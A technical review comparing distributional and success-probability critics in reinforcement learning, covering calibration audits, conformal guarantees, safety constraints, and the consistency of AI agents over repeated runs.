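Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, found no benefit from distributional critics. They froze a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained a small correction to its actions. On the two hardest tasks, a critic trained with squared error learned at least as fast as C51 and two quantile critics. Every version eventually reached a near-perfect success rate.

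They explain this by looking at what the correction changed. Midway through training on a peg-insertion task, they compared the critic's values with and without the correction on 1,024 sampled state-action pairs. The correction barely changed the actions, but it shifted the average value by 0.27, and squared error measures that kind of shift directly. A distributional critic also has to learn the shape of the distribution, which is harder and gave no advantage here.

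The size of the benefit from a distributional critic depends on the task and the rest of the algorithm. Replacing a distributional critic with a scalar one usually changes the loss function too, so comparisons of the two can't separate the effects of these changes. They also measure average returns and learning speed, which are weak evidence of whether a critic can tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

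### Tests on the same threshold

Direct tests of a distributional critic against a success critic on the same threshold are hard to find. One of the closest is *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which trains robot policies with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. One version received only a pass/fail reward at the end of each run and relied on PPO's critic. Another received rewards from a separate model trained on earlier runs to predict the probability of success. The separate model estimated success more accurately than PPO's critic, and the policy trained on its rewards learned better.

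With a pass/fail reward at the end, both models in principle estimate the same quantity, so this also suggests that how a critic learns can matter more than what it represents. But the experiment doesn't include a distributional critic.

A proper test would give both critics the same network, data and remaining target, then run the resulting policies many times, especially if failures are rare. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from 0.2%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 23,500 runs of each policy. Distinguishing 5% from 10% takes about 430. Training is also random, so the experimenter has to repeat this for several training runs of each method.

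Until someone runs such tests, the case for either critic rests on theory and indirect evidence. Theory favours the success critic for a fixed threshold, because it uses all its capacity to estimate the probability that the designer needs. A distributional critic might still learn faster from near misses.

### Language models

Language models often train on pass/fail rewards, because a program can check a final answer or the result of a task. Their critics then need to predict only a success probability. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses such a critic to decide which steps of a long run deserve credit. If p̂ⱼ is the predicted probability of success after j further steps, and the final prediction is replaced by the outcome, 1 or 0, the credit for an action is

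$$\hat A=\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\lambda^{j}\left(\hat p_{j+1}-\hat p_j\right)$$

Here H is the number of steps left and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later changes. Suppose the prediction is 0.4 before an action and 0.7 after it, then falls to 0.6, and the run succeeds. With λ = 0 the action's credit is 0.3, the immediate change. With λ = 1 it is 0.6, the difference between the outcome and the starting prediction. With λ = 0.9 it is 0.3 − 0.09 + 0.324 = 0.534.

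The paper proves that this credit ranks two actions correctly on average if their true success probabilities differ by more than a margin that allows for the critic's error. This condition becomes harder to meet as reliability improves. A critic accurate to within a few percentage points can tell a 60% chance of success from an 80% chance, but may not distinguish 99.8% from 99.9%.

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi et al., 2025) uses a distributional critic instead. For each token the language model writes, the critic predicts the return at 200 quantile levels. The algorithm calculates the advantage (how much better an action turned out than expected) separately at each level, then trains the policy on the average. Because every step of this calculation is linear, the average equals the ordinary advantage calculated from the critic's means. The distribution can therefore affect the policy only by changing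 how well the critic learns those means.

Zhu and colleagues also add loss terms that narrow the lower tail of the predicted distribution and widen the upper one, to make training more robust to wrong rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions whose answer labels came from a majority vote of the model's own attempts, so some labels were wrong.

| Method | Average accuracy on seven tests |
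|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.64% |
| PPO with a scalar critic | 37.34% |
| DVPO with tail control switched off | 36.44% |
| DVPO | 39.63% |

DVPO beat PPO, but without tail control it did worse, so the gain doesn't seem to come from learning a distribution as such. The tail-control result is uncertain because two sets of competition maths problems, AIME24 and AMC23, account for about 86% of the difference between the last two rows. A critic that deliberately narrows its lower tail is also a poor source of failure probabilities.

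### Robots

Robot learning also uses categorical value heads. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence that improves a robot policy through practice. People label each run as a success or failure. The reward is −1 per step, with a large extra penalty at the end of a failed run. A value network predicts the remaining return as probabilities over 201 bins, and learns from the returns of finished runs with a cross-entropy loss. Because the network doesn't bootstrap, it avoids the errors that build up when C51 repeatedly projects its predictions.

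The algorithm then reduces the distribution to its mean and uses the mean to estimate each action's advantage. It marks an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise, then trains the policy on all the data with this mark as an extra input. When the robot is operating, the policy receives the positive mark.

RECAP roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding varied laundry, and more than doubled successes per hour. These experiments don't show whether the categorical head contributed to these gains, because they changed how the policy used the value function, not the value function itself. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses RECAP to illustrate training that cycles through collecting data, updating the policy and testing it on the robot.

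In this case, the return distribution contains more information about reliability than its mean does. Suppose one action always succeeds in 40 steps, while another succeeds in 20 steps 95% of the time and otherwise fails with a return of −300. Their mean returns are −40 and −34, so the less reliable action has the higher mean. The predicted distribution shows the 5% chance of failure because every failure has a far lower return than any success, but the algorithm discards this information when it takes the mean. A larger failure penalty would reverse the ranking, as would a separate success critic or an agent that read the success probability from the bins.

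### Which approach to use

The table assumes that the designer wants to maximise or verify the probability of success. The monitoring row needs a caveat because learned distributions can be very inaccurate. On one simulated running task in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, ranges meant to contain 80% of real returns contained at most 5%.

| Situation | Suitable approach | Reason |
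|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail task | Success critic with a cross-entropy loss and no discounting | The return distribution is just the success probability |
| Dense rewards, fixed threshold | Success critic with the remaining target as an input, trained on random targets | It predicts the required probability directly, and easy targets provide successes early in training |
| Dense rewards, changing thresholds | Either critic, with the remaining target as an input to both critic and policy | The distribution for one policy doesn't give the best policy at a new threshold |
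| Rare failures | Success critic with staged failures and reweighting; a distributional critic if failures are gradual | Ordinary runs contain few failures, and near misses help only when they resemble failures |
| Monitoring a fixed policy | Distributional critic, checked against new rollouts | One critic covers every threshold, but its estimates may be biased |

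## Checking a learned distribution against real outcomes

A bootstrapped critic helps produce its own training targets, so a low training loss doesn't show that its probabilities are right. In a language-model experiment in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), the critic soon explained almost all the variance in its bootstrapped targets while policy training remained unstable. The targets were easy to predict because they contained the critic's own estimates. The confidence intervals that Cheng and Zhang build around learned quantiles don't show that the probabilities are right either, because they leave out the projection error. An independent check has to compare the probabilities with the outcomes of finished runs.

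### From a prediction to a test

If the task runs in a simulator, a designer can test a predicted tail probability in five steps.

1. Find states where the prediction would change a decision, such as those where one action appears to meet the failure limit and another appears to miss it. Add some states where the critic predicts no difference, since it may have overlooked a real risk.
2. Save the complete state of the simulator, including variables that the agent can't see, along with the remaining target if the agent uses one.
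3. Restart from the saved state, force the action in question, then follow the policy that the critic describes until the run ends. Repeat this thousands of times with fresh random numbers.
4. Compare the share of runs that reach the threshold with the predicted probability, and put a confidence interval around that share.
5. Allow for the number of tests. At the 5% level, 245 tests of a perfect critic would produce about 12 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the average proportion of false alarms among all the alarms.

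Suppose the designer tolerates a 1% failure rate and the critic's predictions favour action B:

| Action | Predicted failure rate | Failures in 2,000 rollouts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10 (0.5%) | 0.3% to 0.9% |
| B | 0.5% | 30 (1.5%) | 1.1% to 2.1% |

Both predictions lie outside their intervals, and the agent should have chosen A. The same 2,000 rollouts are too few to support a claim of 99.9% reliability, which requires about 3,000 runs without a failure.

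The rollouts also have to measure the same quantity the critic predicts. If the critic predicts discounted returns, the designer should first compare its predictions with the discounted returns from the rollouts, then separately count how many runs met the user's undiscounted requirement. Otherwise the designer can't tell an error in the critic from a badly chosen threshold.

### Coverage and calibration curves

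Testing one state at a time takes many rollouts, so a designer can instead pool many states with one observed return each. For every state, the designer checks whether the observed return falls between the critic's 10% and 90% quantiles. Over many states, about 80% should. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026), which trains language models to predict numbers, calls the gap between this nominal percentage and the observed one the coverage error. For nominal 90% intervals, the coverage error averaged 0.42 under one training method and 0.03 under another.

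For reliability, the lower end of the distribution matters most, so the designer should also count how many returns fall below the predicted 1% quantile. Returns measured at successive steps of one run share most of their rewards, so 1,000 steps of a single run provide far less evidence than 1,000 separate runs.

A calibration curve tests threshold probabilities. The designer groups states by predicted success probability and plots the observed success rate of each group. If the critic is calibrated, runs from states with a predicted probability of about 90% succeed about 90% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and observed rates, weighted by group size, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group.

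A critic can have a perfect calibration curve and still be useless for choosing actions. Suppose runs always succeed from half of the states and succeed 80% of the time from the rest. A critic that predicts 90% everywhere is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), improves from 0.09 to 0.08 if it instead predicts 100% for the first half and 80% for the rest.

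### Coverage of critics for simulated robots

*Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* includes a coverage test on four locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. After a million training steps, the researchers froze each policy and compared the returns of new rollouts with the predictions of four distributional critics: the paper's own method, IQN and two others with equally weighted atoms.

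| Task | Real returns inside nominal 80% intervals | After removing the error in the mean | Predicted spread relative to real spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0–5% | 92–97% | 1.4–2.0 |
| Walker2d | 2–51% | 95–100% | 1.3–4.9 |
| Hopper | 0–24% | 99–100% | 3.0–22 |
| Ant | 3–27% | 80–93% | 0.7–1.5 |

On HalfCheetah, most of the error was in the critics' mean predictions, which were 50 to 88 units of return too low, partly because the agent trains two critics and bootstraps from the lower prediction to avoid overestimating returns. An ordinary scalar critic was also 55 units too low, so the bias isn't specific to distributional critics. With this bias removed, the prediction intervals contained too many returns because the predicted distributions were too wide.

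An error in the predicted mean can make a threshold probability badly wrong. The HalfCheetah predictions were off by about four to seven standard deviations of the real returns. Suppose returns are normally distributed and the threshold is two standard deviations below the mean, so 97.7% of runs succeed. A critic with the right spread but a mean four standard deviations too low would predict a 2.3% success rate. It could still rank actions correctly if its error were the same for all of them.

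### An audit of predicted trade-offs

*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) tested the ranking of actions in QR-DQN, C51 and IQN agents on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It used five training runs per game for QR-DQN and three per game for each of C51 and IQN, 33 runs in total.

For each state, Prasad took the two actions with the highest predicted means and calculated an excess gap:

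$$\Delta = W(A,B)-\left|\mu_A-\mu_B\right|$$

The excess gap is W − |μ_A − μ_B|, where W is the Wasserstein distance between the return distributions of A and B, and μ_A and μ_B are their means. Suppose A always returns 5, and B returns 4 or 12 with equal probability. The quantiles differ by 1 in the lower half and 7 in the upper half, so W is the average, 4. The means differ by 3, so the excess gap is 1. If B returned 6 or 14 instead, W and the difference in means would both be 5, and the excess gap would be 0.

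The excess gap is zero exactly when one action is at least as good as the other at every quantile, and therefore at every threshold. When the gap is positive, the better action depends on the threshold. In the first case, A is more likely to reach 5 and B is more likely to reach 6. A positive predicted gap therefore means the critic predicts a risk trade-off between the two actions.

In each training run, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by predicted excess gap and tested 49, favoring those ranked highest. Prasad ran 2,000 rollouts of each of the two actions from saved simulator states, with the agent following its greedy policy after the forced action. Prasad counted a trade-off as confirmed if the measured gap was larger than the gap between two halves of the same action's rollouts, which differ only by chance, and a prediction as refuted if it was larger than the rollouts could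 plausibly support.

Two earlier versions of the audit gave wrong answers. In the first, copying the simulator also copied its random number generator, so every rollout replayed the same future. The real risk therefore seemed to be zero, and every predicted trade-off looked false. The program gave no error, and Prasad noticed only because a game with random events was behaving deterministically. Giving each copy its own random seed fixes this.

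The second version used 200 rollouts and a fixed cut-off of 0.05. It confirmed two-thirds of the predictions, but all of these confirmations were noise. The measured excess gap can't be negative, so two samples from the same distribution almost always show a positive gap. On one Breakout state, this noise averaged about 0.07 with 200 rollouts and exceeded 0.22 in 5% of trials. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so using 2,000 rollouts cuts it by a factor of about three. An observed success rate doesn't have this bias because it can come out too low as easily as too high.

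### What the audit found

The table gives the share of predicted trade-offs that Prasad refuted among the top 2% of each ranking.

| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

The audit did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states, although it could typically detect gaps above about 0.07. The average correlation between predicted and measured gaps was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every critic and game. In some Breakout states, the agent had already lost the ball and all 2,000 rollouts gave the same return, but the critic still predicted a trade-off of up to 0.44.

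The high refutation rates at the top of the rankings are less informative than they seem, because small predictions are hard to refute and sorting noisy predictions by size puts the largest errors first. Prasad shuffled the QR-DQN predictions among the tested states, which removed any link to the truth, and got a refutation rate of 81%, compared with 79% for the real predictions. The critics were no better than chance at assigning their strongest predictions to the right states.

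Under greedy play, the games contain few real trade-offs, if any, so the measured gaps are mostly noise and even a perfect critic's predictions would correlate little with them. A perfect critic would still predict gaps near zero, though, and these critics didn't. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the critics predict risks that don't exist, but it provides little evidence about whether they would detect real ones.

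To check that the audit could recognise real risk, Prasad built a ten-step corridor. At each step the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and a gamble that adds or subtracts a known amount with equal probability. The audit confirmed 143 of 147 tested states (97%), and the other four had no trade-off to find. The predicted and measured gaps correlated at 0.92. When Prasad reduced the gambles to between 0.05 and 0.4, the audit still confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that C51 and IQN both found the policy with the highest 10% CVaR in all six training runs on another task with a known best policy.

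These controls show that the critics can learn real risk, but the conditions were easy. In the corridor, the agent can see the size of each gamble and receives the outcome immediately. In most games, risk comes from events many steps later, and Prasad has no ground truth for small risks of that kind.

For a pretrained QR-DQN agent on the full Atari version of Breakout, the audit refuted all 14 top predictions. On Seaquest it refuted only 2 of 14, because the predicted gaps averaged about 0.02, below the noise level of about 0.03. These agents had trained without the random action repeats that Prasad used in testing, so this isn't an independent replication. Prasad also did the whole audit alone, but others can repeat it because the code and raw returns are public and the computing cost less than $9.

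### Acting on the predicted risk

Prasad also tested whether an agent would make safer choices by following the critic's 10% CVaR instead of its mean. The test used only states from the top of the ranking where rollouts showed a clear difference in true CVaR between actions. These states don't necessarily involve a trade-off between mean and CVaR, because one action may be better at every quantile.

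| Critic and game | States | CVaR picks the safer action | Mean picks the safer action |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% |

In Breakout, following QR-DQN's CVaR cut the average loss in true CVaR from 1.36 to 0.20. In Seaquest it raised the loss from 0.30 to 0.65, and the critic picked the safer action only 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. That result is borderline because it comes from only 35 states, and its 95% interval runs from about 21% to 51%. At the 25% CVaR level, the critic picked the safer action only 24% of the time, which is much harder to explain by chance. IQN helped in Breakout, was at chance level in Seaquest and did worse than the mean in Asterix.

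A designer can't tell in advance which of these cases applies. Prasad trained a classifier on 13 features of the predicted distributions to identify the unsupported predictions, and it did no better than a rule based on the size of the prediction. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) reports a more useful warning sign on a simulated puzzle task. The researchers shifted the first action by increasing amounts and measured the error of two critics against 64 rollouts. The disagreement between the critics rose with their error, with a correlation of 0.94, but over only six levels of shift. Disagreement may help detect an unfamiliar action without helping to determine which of two familiar actions is riskier.

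### Ensembles, risk-sensitive training and recalibration

Three common fixes didn't solve the problem in Prasad's tests. The first was training QR-DQN to maximise its own 25% CVaR. The audit still refuted 88–98% of the strongest predictions and confirmed none.

Averaging the quantiles of five critics helped a little, lowering the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. The audit confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout and none in the other games. Averaging reduces errors that differ between critics but can't add information missing from all of them.

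For the third repair, recalibration, Prasad fitted a curve that converts predicted gaps into measured ones without changing their order, then tested it on new states. In the corridor task, the refutations disappeared and the critic still identified 98–99% of the real trade-offs. In MinAtar, the curve shrank the strongest predictions to 12–22% of their original size. The critic passed the test there because it predicted almost no risk, and it no longer predicted any real trade-off.

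The method in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same limit for ordinary value functions. It groups states with similar predicted values and adjusts the predictions until they agree, on average, with the Bellman targets in each group. This works even if the original network was badly wrong, but the result can be no more accurate than the best function of the original predictions, so if a critic gives a safe state and a dangerous one the same value, recalibration can't separate them.

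### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval with a coverage guarantee, without assuming that the critic is accurate. Suppose we measure the size of the critic's error on 99 runs not used in training. If a new run comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the earlier errors, so the critic's prediction plus or minus that earlier error is a 90% interval.

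Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, extend this to tasks that never end, where nobody can observe a complete return. They add up the rewards from k observed steps, then estimate the rest of the return with a random draw from the critic's distribution at the state reached. They measure the error of the predicted mean against these partly observed returns. Because the states in the recorded data may differ from those in deployment, they resample the data with weights that correct for the difference.

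As the calibration set grows, their intervals cover the true return with a probability of at least

$$1-\alpha-\text{(error in the weights)}-\sqrt{2L\gamma^{k}\,\varepsilon}$$

where 1 − α is the nominal coverage, L is the highest density of the returns and ε is the critic's largest expected Wasserstein error. This is the square root that appeared when converting Wasserstein errors into threshold errors, reduced by the k real rewards. With L = 0.1, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.8 and k = 5, the last term is 5.7 percentage points, so a nominal 90% interval has a guarantee of 84% even if the weights are exact. With γ = 0.99 the guarantee falls to about 80%.

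In two small simulated tasks with γ = 0.8, the method's coverage stayed close to the nominal 90%, which is better than its theory guarantees. Intervals read directly from the learned quantiles covered too few returns. Using longer stretches of real rewards made the intervals wider. The theory assumes that returns have a bounded density, which excludes pass/fail tasks.

Coverage is also an average over states. An interval that covers 96% of returns from ordinary states and none from dangerous states, which make up 1% of the total, still has 95% coverage overall. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee also averages over calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give lower coverage. With 99 calibration errors and a 90% target, the actual coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage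 points. A stricter version of the method guarantees the target for a chosen fraction of calibration sets, such as 95%.

For reliability, the designer needs only a lower bound on the return. If a valid 99.9% lower bound is at least c, the return reaches c with probability at least 99.9%, on average over states. But computing such a bound requires at least 999 calibration returns, and with exactly 999, the single worst error determines the bound.

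Changing the policy weakens the guarantee further, because the new policy visits different states. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that a designer can reweight the calibration errors by how much more often the new policy visits each state. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that these weights are hard to calculate when states have many dimensions, which has limited the use of such methods.

### The same test for a success critic

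A success critic needs the same test. The designer restarts the simulator with the same remaining target, follows the agent's policy and compares the success rate with the critic's single predicted probability. Farhi's critic would fail whenever γ is below 1, because its prediction would not be a real probability.

*Start Classifying* (2026) applies this test to language models that solve competition maths problems. The researchers stopped solutions at four points, had the model finish each of the 7,680 partial solutions 256 times, and compared the share of correct answers with the critic's prediction. A critic trained with squared error was overconfident where the model was likely to fail. It predicted an average success probability of about 60% in solutions that turned out wrong. On partial solutions with a true success probability below 50%, its Brier score was 0.296, while always predicting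 50% would have scored no worse than 0.25.

Training with the HL-Gauss loss cut that score to 0.121, but the maximum calibration error was still 0.30, meaning the critic was off by 30 percentage points in its worst group of predictions. The resulting model also solved more problems, averaging 18.7% across five tests against 15.9% for squared error. A plain success critic with a cross-entropy loss averaged 15.5%, so cross-entropy alone doesn't guarantee a better policy.

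A higher reliability target requires more restarted rollouts, and 256 are too few to distinguish a prediction of 99.9% from one of 99.99%. To compare a success critic with a distributional one, the designer should run the rollouts from states where their predictions fall on opposite sides of the failure limit.

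## What a return distribution leaves out

Even an exact return distribution describes only the total reward of one policy in one environment. Reliability often depends on other things too, and a success critic also leaves out most of them.

### Randomness and ignorance

A return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment, but not epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Suppose one distributional critic has learned from five runs of a policy and another from 3,000, and every run succeeded. Both critics can predict certain success. But at 95% confidence, five successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, while 3,000 rule out anything above 0.1%. A success critic has the same limitation, because it would output 100% in both cases.

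*Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) points out that the two kinds of uncertainty also mix in a trained network. Where data are scarce, a quantile head's outputs differ partly because the network hasn't learned the right values, and this spread looks like risk. The paper's remedy is to train two networks that should agree where there are data and differ elsewhere. Half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and the covariance of their outputs across quantile levels estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.

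| Situation | Network A's four outputs | Network B's four outputs | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have learned a fair gamble between 0 and 10 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Neither has learned anything | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 10, 10 | 25 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at network B would see a variance of 25 in both rows and take it for real risk.

Clements and colleagues tested two risk-averse agents on a small grid with a cliff. A windy route along the ledge had a mean return of 4.8, and a safe route always returned 4. Both agents learned the safe route, but the one that relied on a single network's variance took longer and fell more often while learning. One limitation is that the networks train on bootstrapped targets, so their disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty about the next step only.

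Later work mostly uses several critics. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) adds an ensemble because distributional learning has no natural way to separate ignorance from randomness. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) measures ignorance by how far the critics' return distributions lie from their average, and randomness by the average variance within each. This measure of ignorance would wrongly be zero for the second row of the table, because both networks put half their outputs at 0 and half at 10 and so have identical distributions. An ensemble of success critics can also reveal ignorance, since critics that have seen little data tend to disagree about the probability of success.

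### Events along the way

A delivery robot that takes a shortcut through a playground may earn a return well above its threshold. Neither the return distribution nor a threshold on the return shows that the robot went through the playground.

The simplest fix is to add a flag to the state that records whether the forbidden event has happened. A run succeeds only if its return reaches c and the flag is still off. A success critic can use this definition without changes, because its reward can be any pass/fail fact about the run. A distributional critic needs either a second output for the event or a penalty large enough to push the return of every run with the event below c, but the penalty changes the return distribution that the critic learns.

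Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require a robot to stay within a set of safe states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. The more common cap on expected total cost is not equivalent. If every unsafe step costs 1, capping the expected cost at δ meets the requirement, because the chance of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them, but the cap can be far too strict. For example, a policy that leaves the safe set in 0.5% of runs, for ten steps each time, meets a 99% requirement, but its expected cost is 0.05, five times the matching cap of 0.01. Assigning a cost only to the first unsafe step makes the expected cost equal to the probability of leaving the safe set, and a flag recording whether the run has already been unsafe identifies that step.

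Mestres and colleagues used their method to train a humanoid robot's whole-body movements and a small drone's navigation around obstacles. Their theory requires many rollouts when failures are rare. For example, it needs at least 8.8 million to estimate the violation probability to within 0.1 percentage points at a single update with 95% confidence. The robot experiments also don't meet all of the theory's assumptions.

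Sometimes a trajectory is unsafe even though no single state in it is. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a stretch exceeds a limit, and therefore labels whole trajectories as safe or unsafe. A critic can predict such a violation only if the state includes the distance travelled and the time elapsed since the stretch began.

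### Which part fell short

If a robot earns a reward of up to 10 for a delivery and is penalized for any damage, a return of 5 could mean a late delivery or an on-time one in which the robot broke a door. A success critic gives even less information, because it estimates only the chance that the return is high enough.

A vector-valued return keeps a separate total for each quantity. Ávila Pires and colleagues extend their planning theory to this case, with one remaining target for each total. The theory then covers constraints on several quantities and homeostatic regulation, which means keeping quantities near set levels, as an animal does with food and water. The critic has to learn the joint distribution of the totals, because their separate distributions don't determine how often a run meets every requirement. If a robot is on time in 95% of runs and causes no damage in 95%, it could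 meet both requirements in anywhere from 90% to 95% of runs. The problem also gets larger, since two totals with 100 possible remaining targets each give the agent 10,000 combinations to handle.

A simpler option is to add a separate critic for safety. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots this way in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*. The safety cost rises when the torso tilts too far, the legs fold too close to the body, or a thigh or shank hits something. A distributional critic predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost, and the method averages the two highest to score how dangerous a situation is. The robot then gets more practice on the terrains and disturbances that score high. The task reward and the policy's loss function stay the same.

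In simulation on fairly difficult terrain, the robots failed in 4.8% of runs, compared with 6.2% under a rule that favoured terrain where the robot was improving fastest. That gap of 1.4 percentage points is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, about 1.8 points. The result on real robots is more convincing, with 63% fewer shank collisions and a reduction in each of three training runs. This use requires less of the critic than a reliability guarantee would, because the critic only has to rank situations by danger.

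### One success rate, many tasks

Suppose agent A succeeds in 90% of runs on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. On a randomly chosen task, both have the same return distribution, with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 0. If a user runs that task eight times, the chance of eight successes is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 for A and 0.90 for B. If the user can check the result and retry once, A succeeds 99% of the time and B still succeeds 90% of the time.

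A success critic that pools the tasks also can't distinguish the two agents. Either kind of critic can if the state identifies the task, because it then predicts a success probability of 0.9 on every task for A, and 1 or 0 depending on the task for B.

Tests of AI agents measure success over repeated runs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims.

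| Model | Single-run success | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If each model's chance of success were the same on every task, none would succeed in all 20 runs on even 0.1% of tasks. All four therefore behave partly like B, GPT-6 Astra much more so than Kimi-K3, although their single-run success rates are almost the same. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once.

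Other tests from 2026 show similar differences. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of security repairs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar single-run success rates, but over four runs GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on 44 of 250 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 66. On *τ²-bench*, a customer-service test, *GRADUS* (2026) reports an agent that nearly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on single runs (0.89 against 0.90) but was less likely to succeed three times in a row (0.78 against 0.82). In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of runs on long coding tasks but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts.

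Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years and found only small gains in overall reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Random sampling of the model's words explains only part of the inconsistency. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) removed this randomness from three agents that operate a desktop computer. Two agents became more consistent and one became less consistent. Clearer instructions helped more, raising a GPT-5 agent's rate of three successes in a row from 45% to 58%.

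A mixture of tasks also changes how much evidence a test provides. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of a measured success rate over M random tasks with N runs each:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{\tau^2}{M}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{NM}$$

Here ρ is the success probability on one task and τ² is its variance across tasks. With 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for A and 6.7 for B. More runs per task would not reduce B's error.

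The rule that about 3,000 runs without a failure support 99.9% reliability is weaker when the runs repeat the same tasks. Suppose an agent always fails on 1% of tasks and succeeds on all others, and a designer runs it 30 times on each of 100 random tasks. There is a 37% chance that the sample includes none of the tasks it fails, in which case the designer would see 3,000 successes from an agent that fails ten times as often as 99.9% reliability allows.

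Training on success probability doesn't reward consistency either, because an extra percentage point counts the same on every task. A designer who needs eight successes in a row could instead maximise the average of ρ⁸, where ρ is the success probability on a task. An extra point at a 90% success rate then adds about 61 times as much as one at 50%. This objective needs groups of runs on the same task, because a single run doesn't show whether eight would succeed.

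### Copies that fail together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a policy, and each copy fails on 0.1% of days. If the failures are independent, at least one copy fails on 63% of days, but ten or more fail on the same day less than once in a million days. If all failures come from a shared cause, such as a faulty software update, all 1,000 copies fail together on 0.1% of days and none fail on other days. Each copy has the same return distribution and success probability in both cases.

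If the company needs every copy to work, the shared cause is better, because all of them succeed on 99.9% of days instead of 37%. Independent failures are far safer if it needs only 99% of the copies to work.

The best reply is to simulate the whole fleet as one system, including its shared causes, and set the threshold for the fleet's total. Either approach can then learn from these runs. Unknown flaws are also a shared cause, since either every copy has the flaw or none does, but they are harder to include in the simulation.

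Dependence between runs also weakens tests, because 3,000 runs on one day with one software version may all benefit from the same lucky condition. Milletarì and Kundu assume that runs of the same task are independent and leave dependent runs for future work.

### New conditions

A return distribution describes the environment that produced the training data. In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) show how quickly the distribution can become outdated when that environment changes. In their experiment, an agent crosses a grid with lava while a light south wind sometimes turns it. They computed a distributional critic for this wind, had the agent follow the critic's CVaR at various risk levels, and then changed the wind without retraining.

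| Wind | Best risk level | Failure rate at the best level | Failure rate at the worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light south (as in training) | 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 7% |
| Light north | 0.1 | 22% | 33% |
| Light east | 0.9 | 34% | 49% |

Every risk level was equally safe in the training wind, so tests in that wind could not have shown which level would work best if the wind changed. After a change, a critic trained to predict success would be just as outdated as the learned return distribution.

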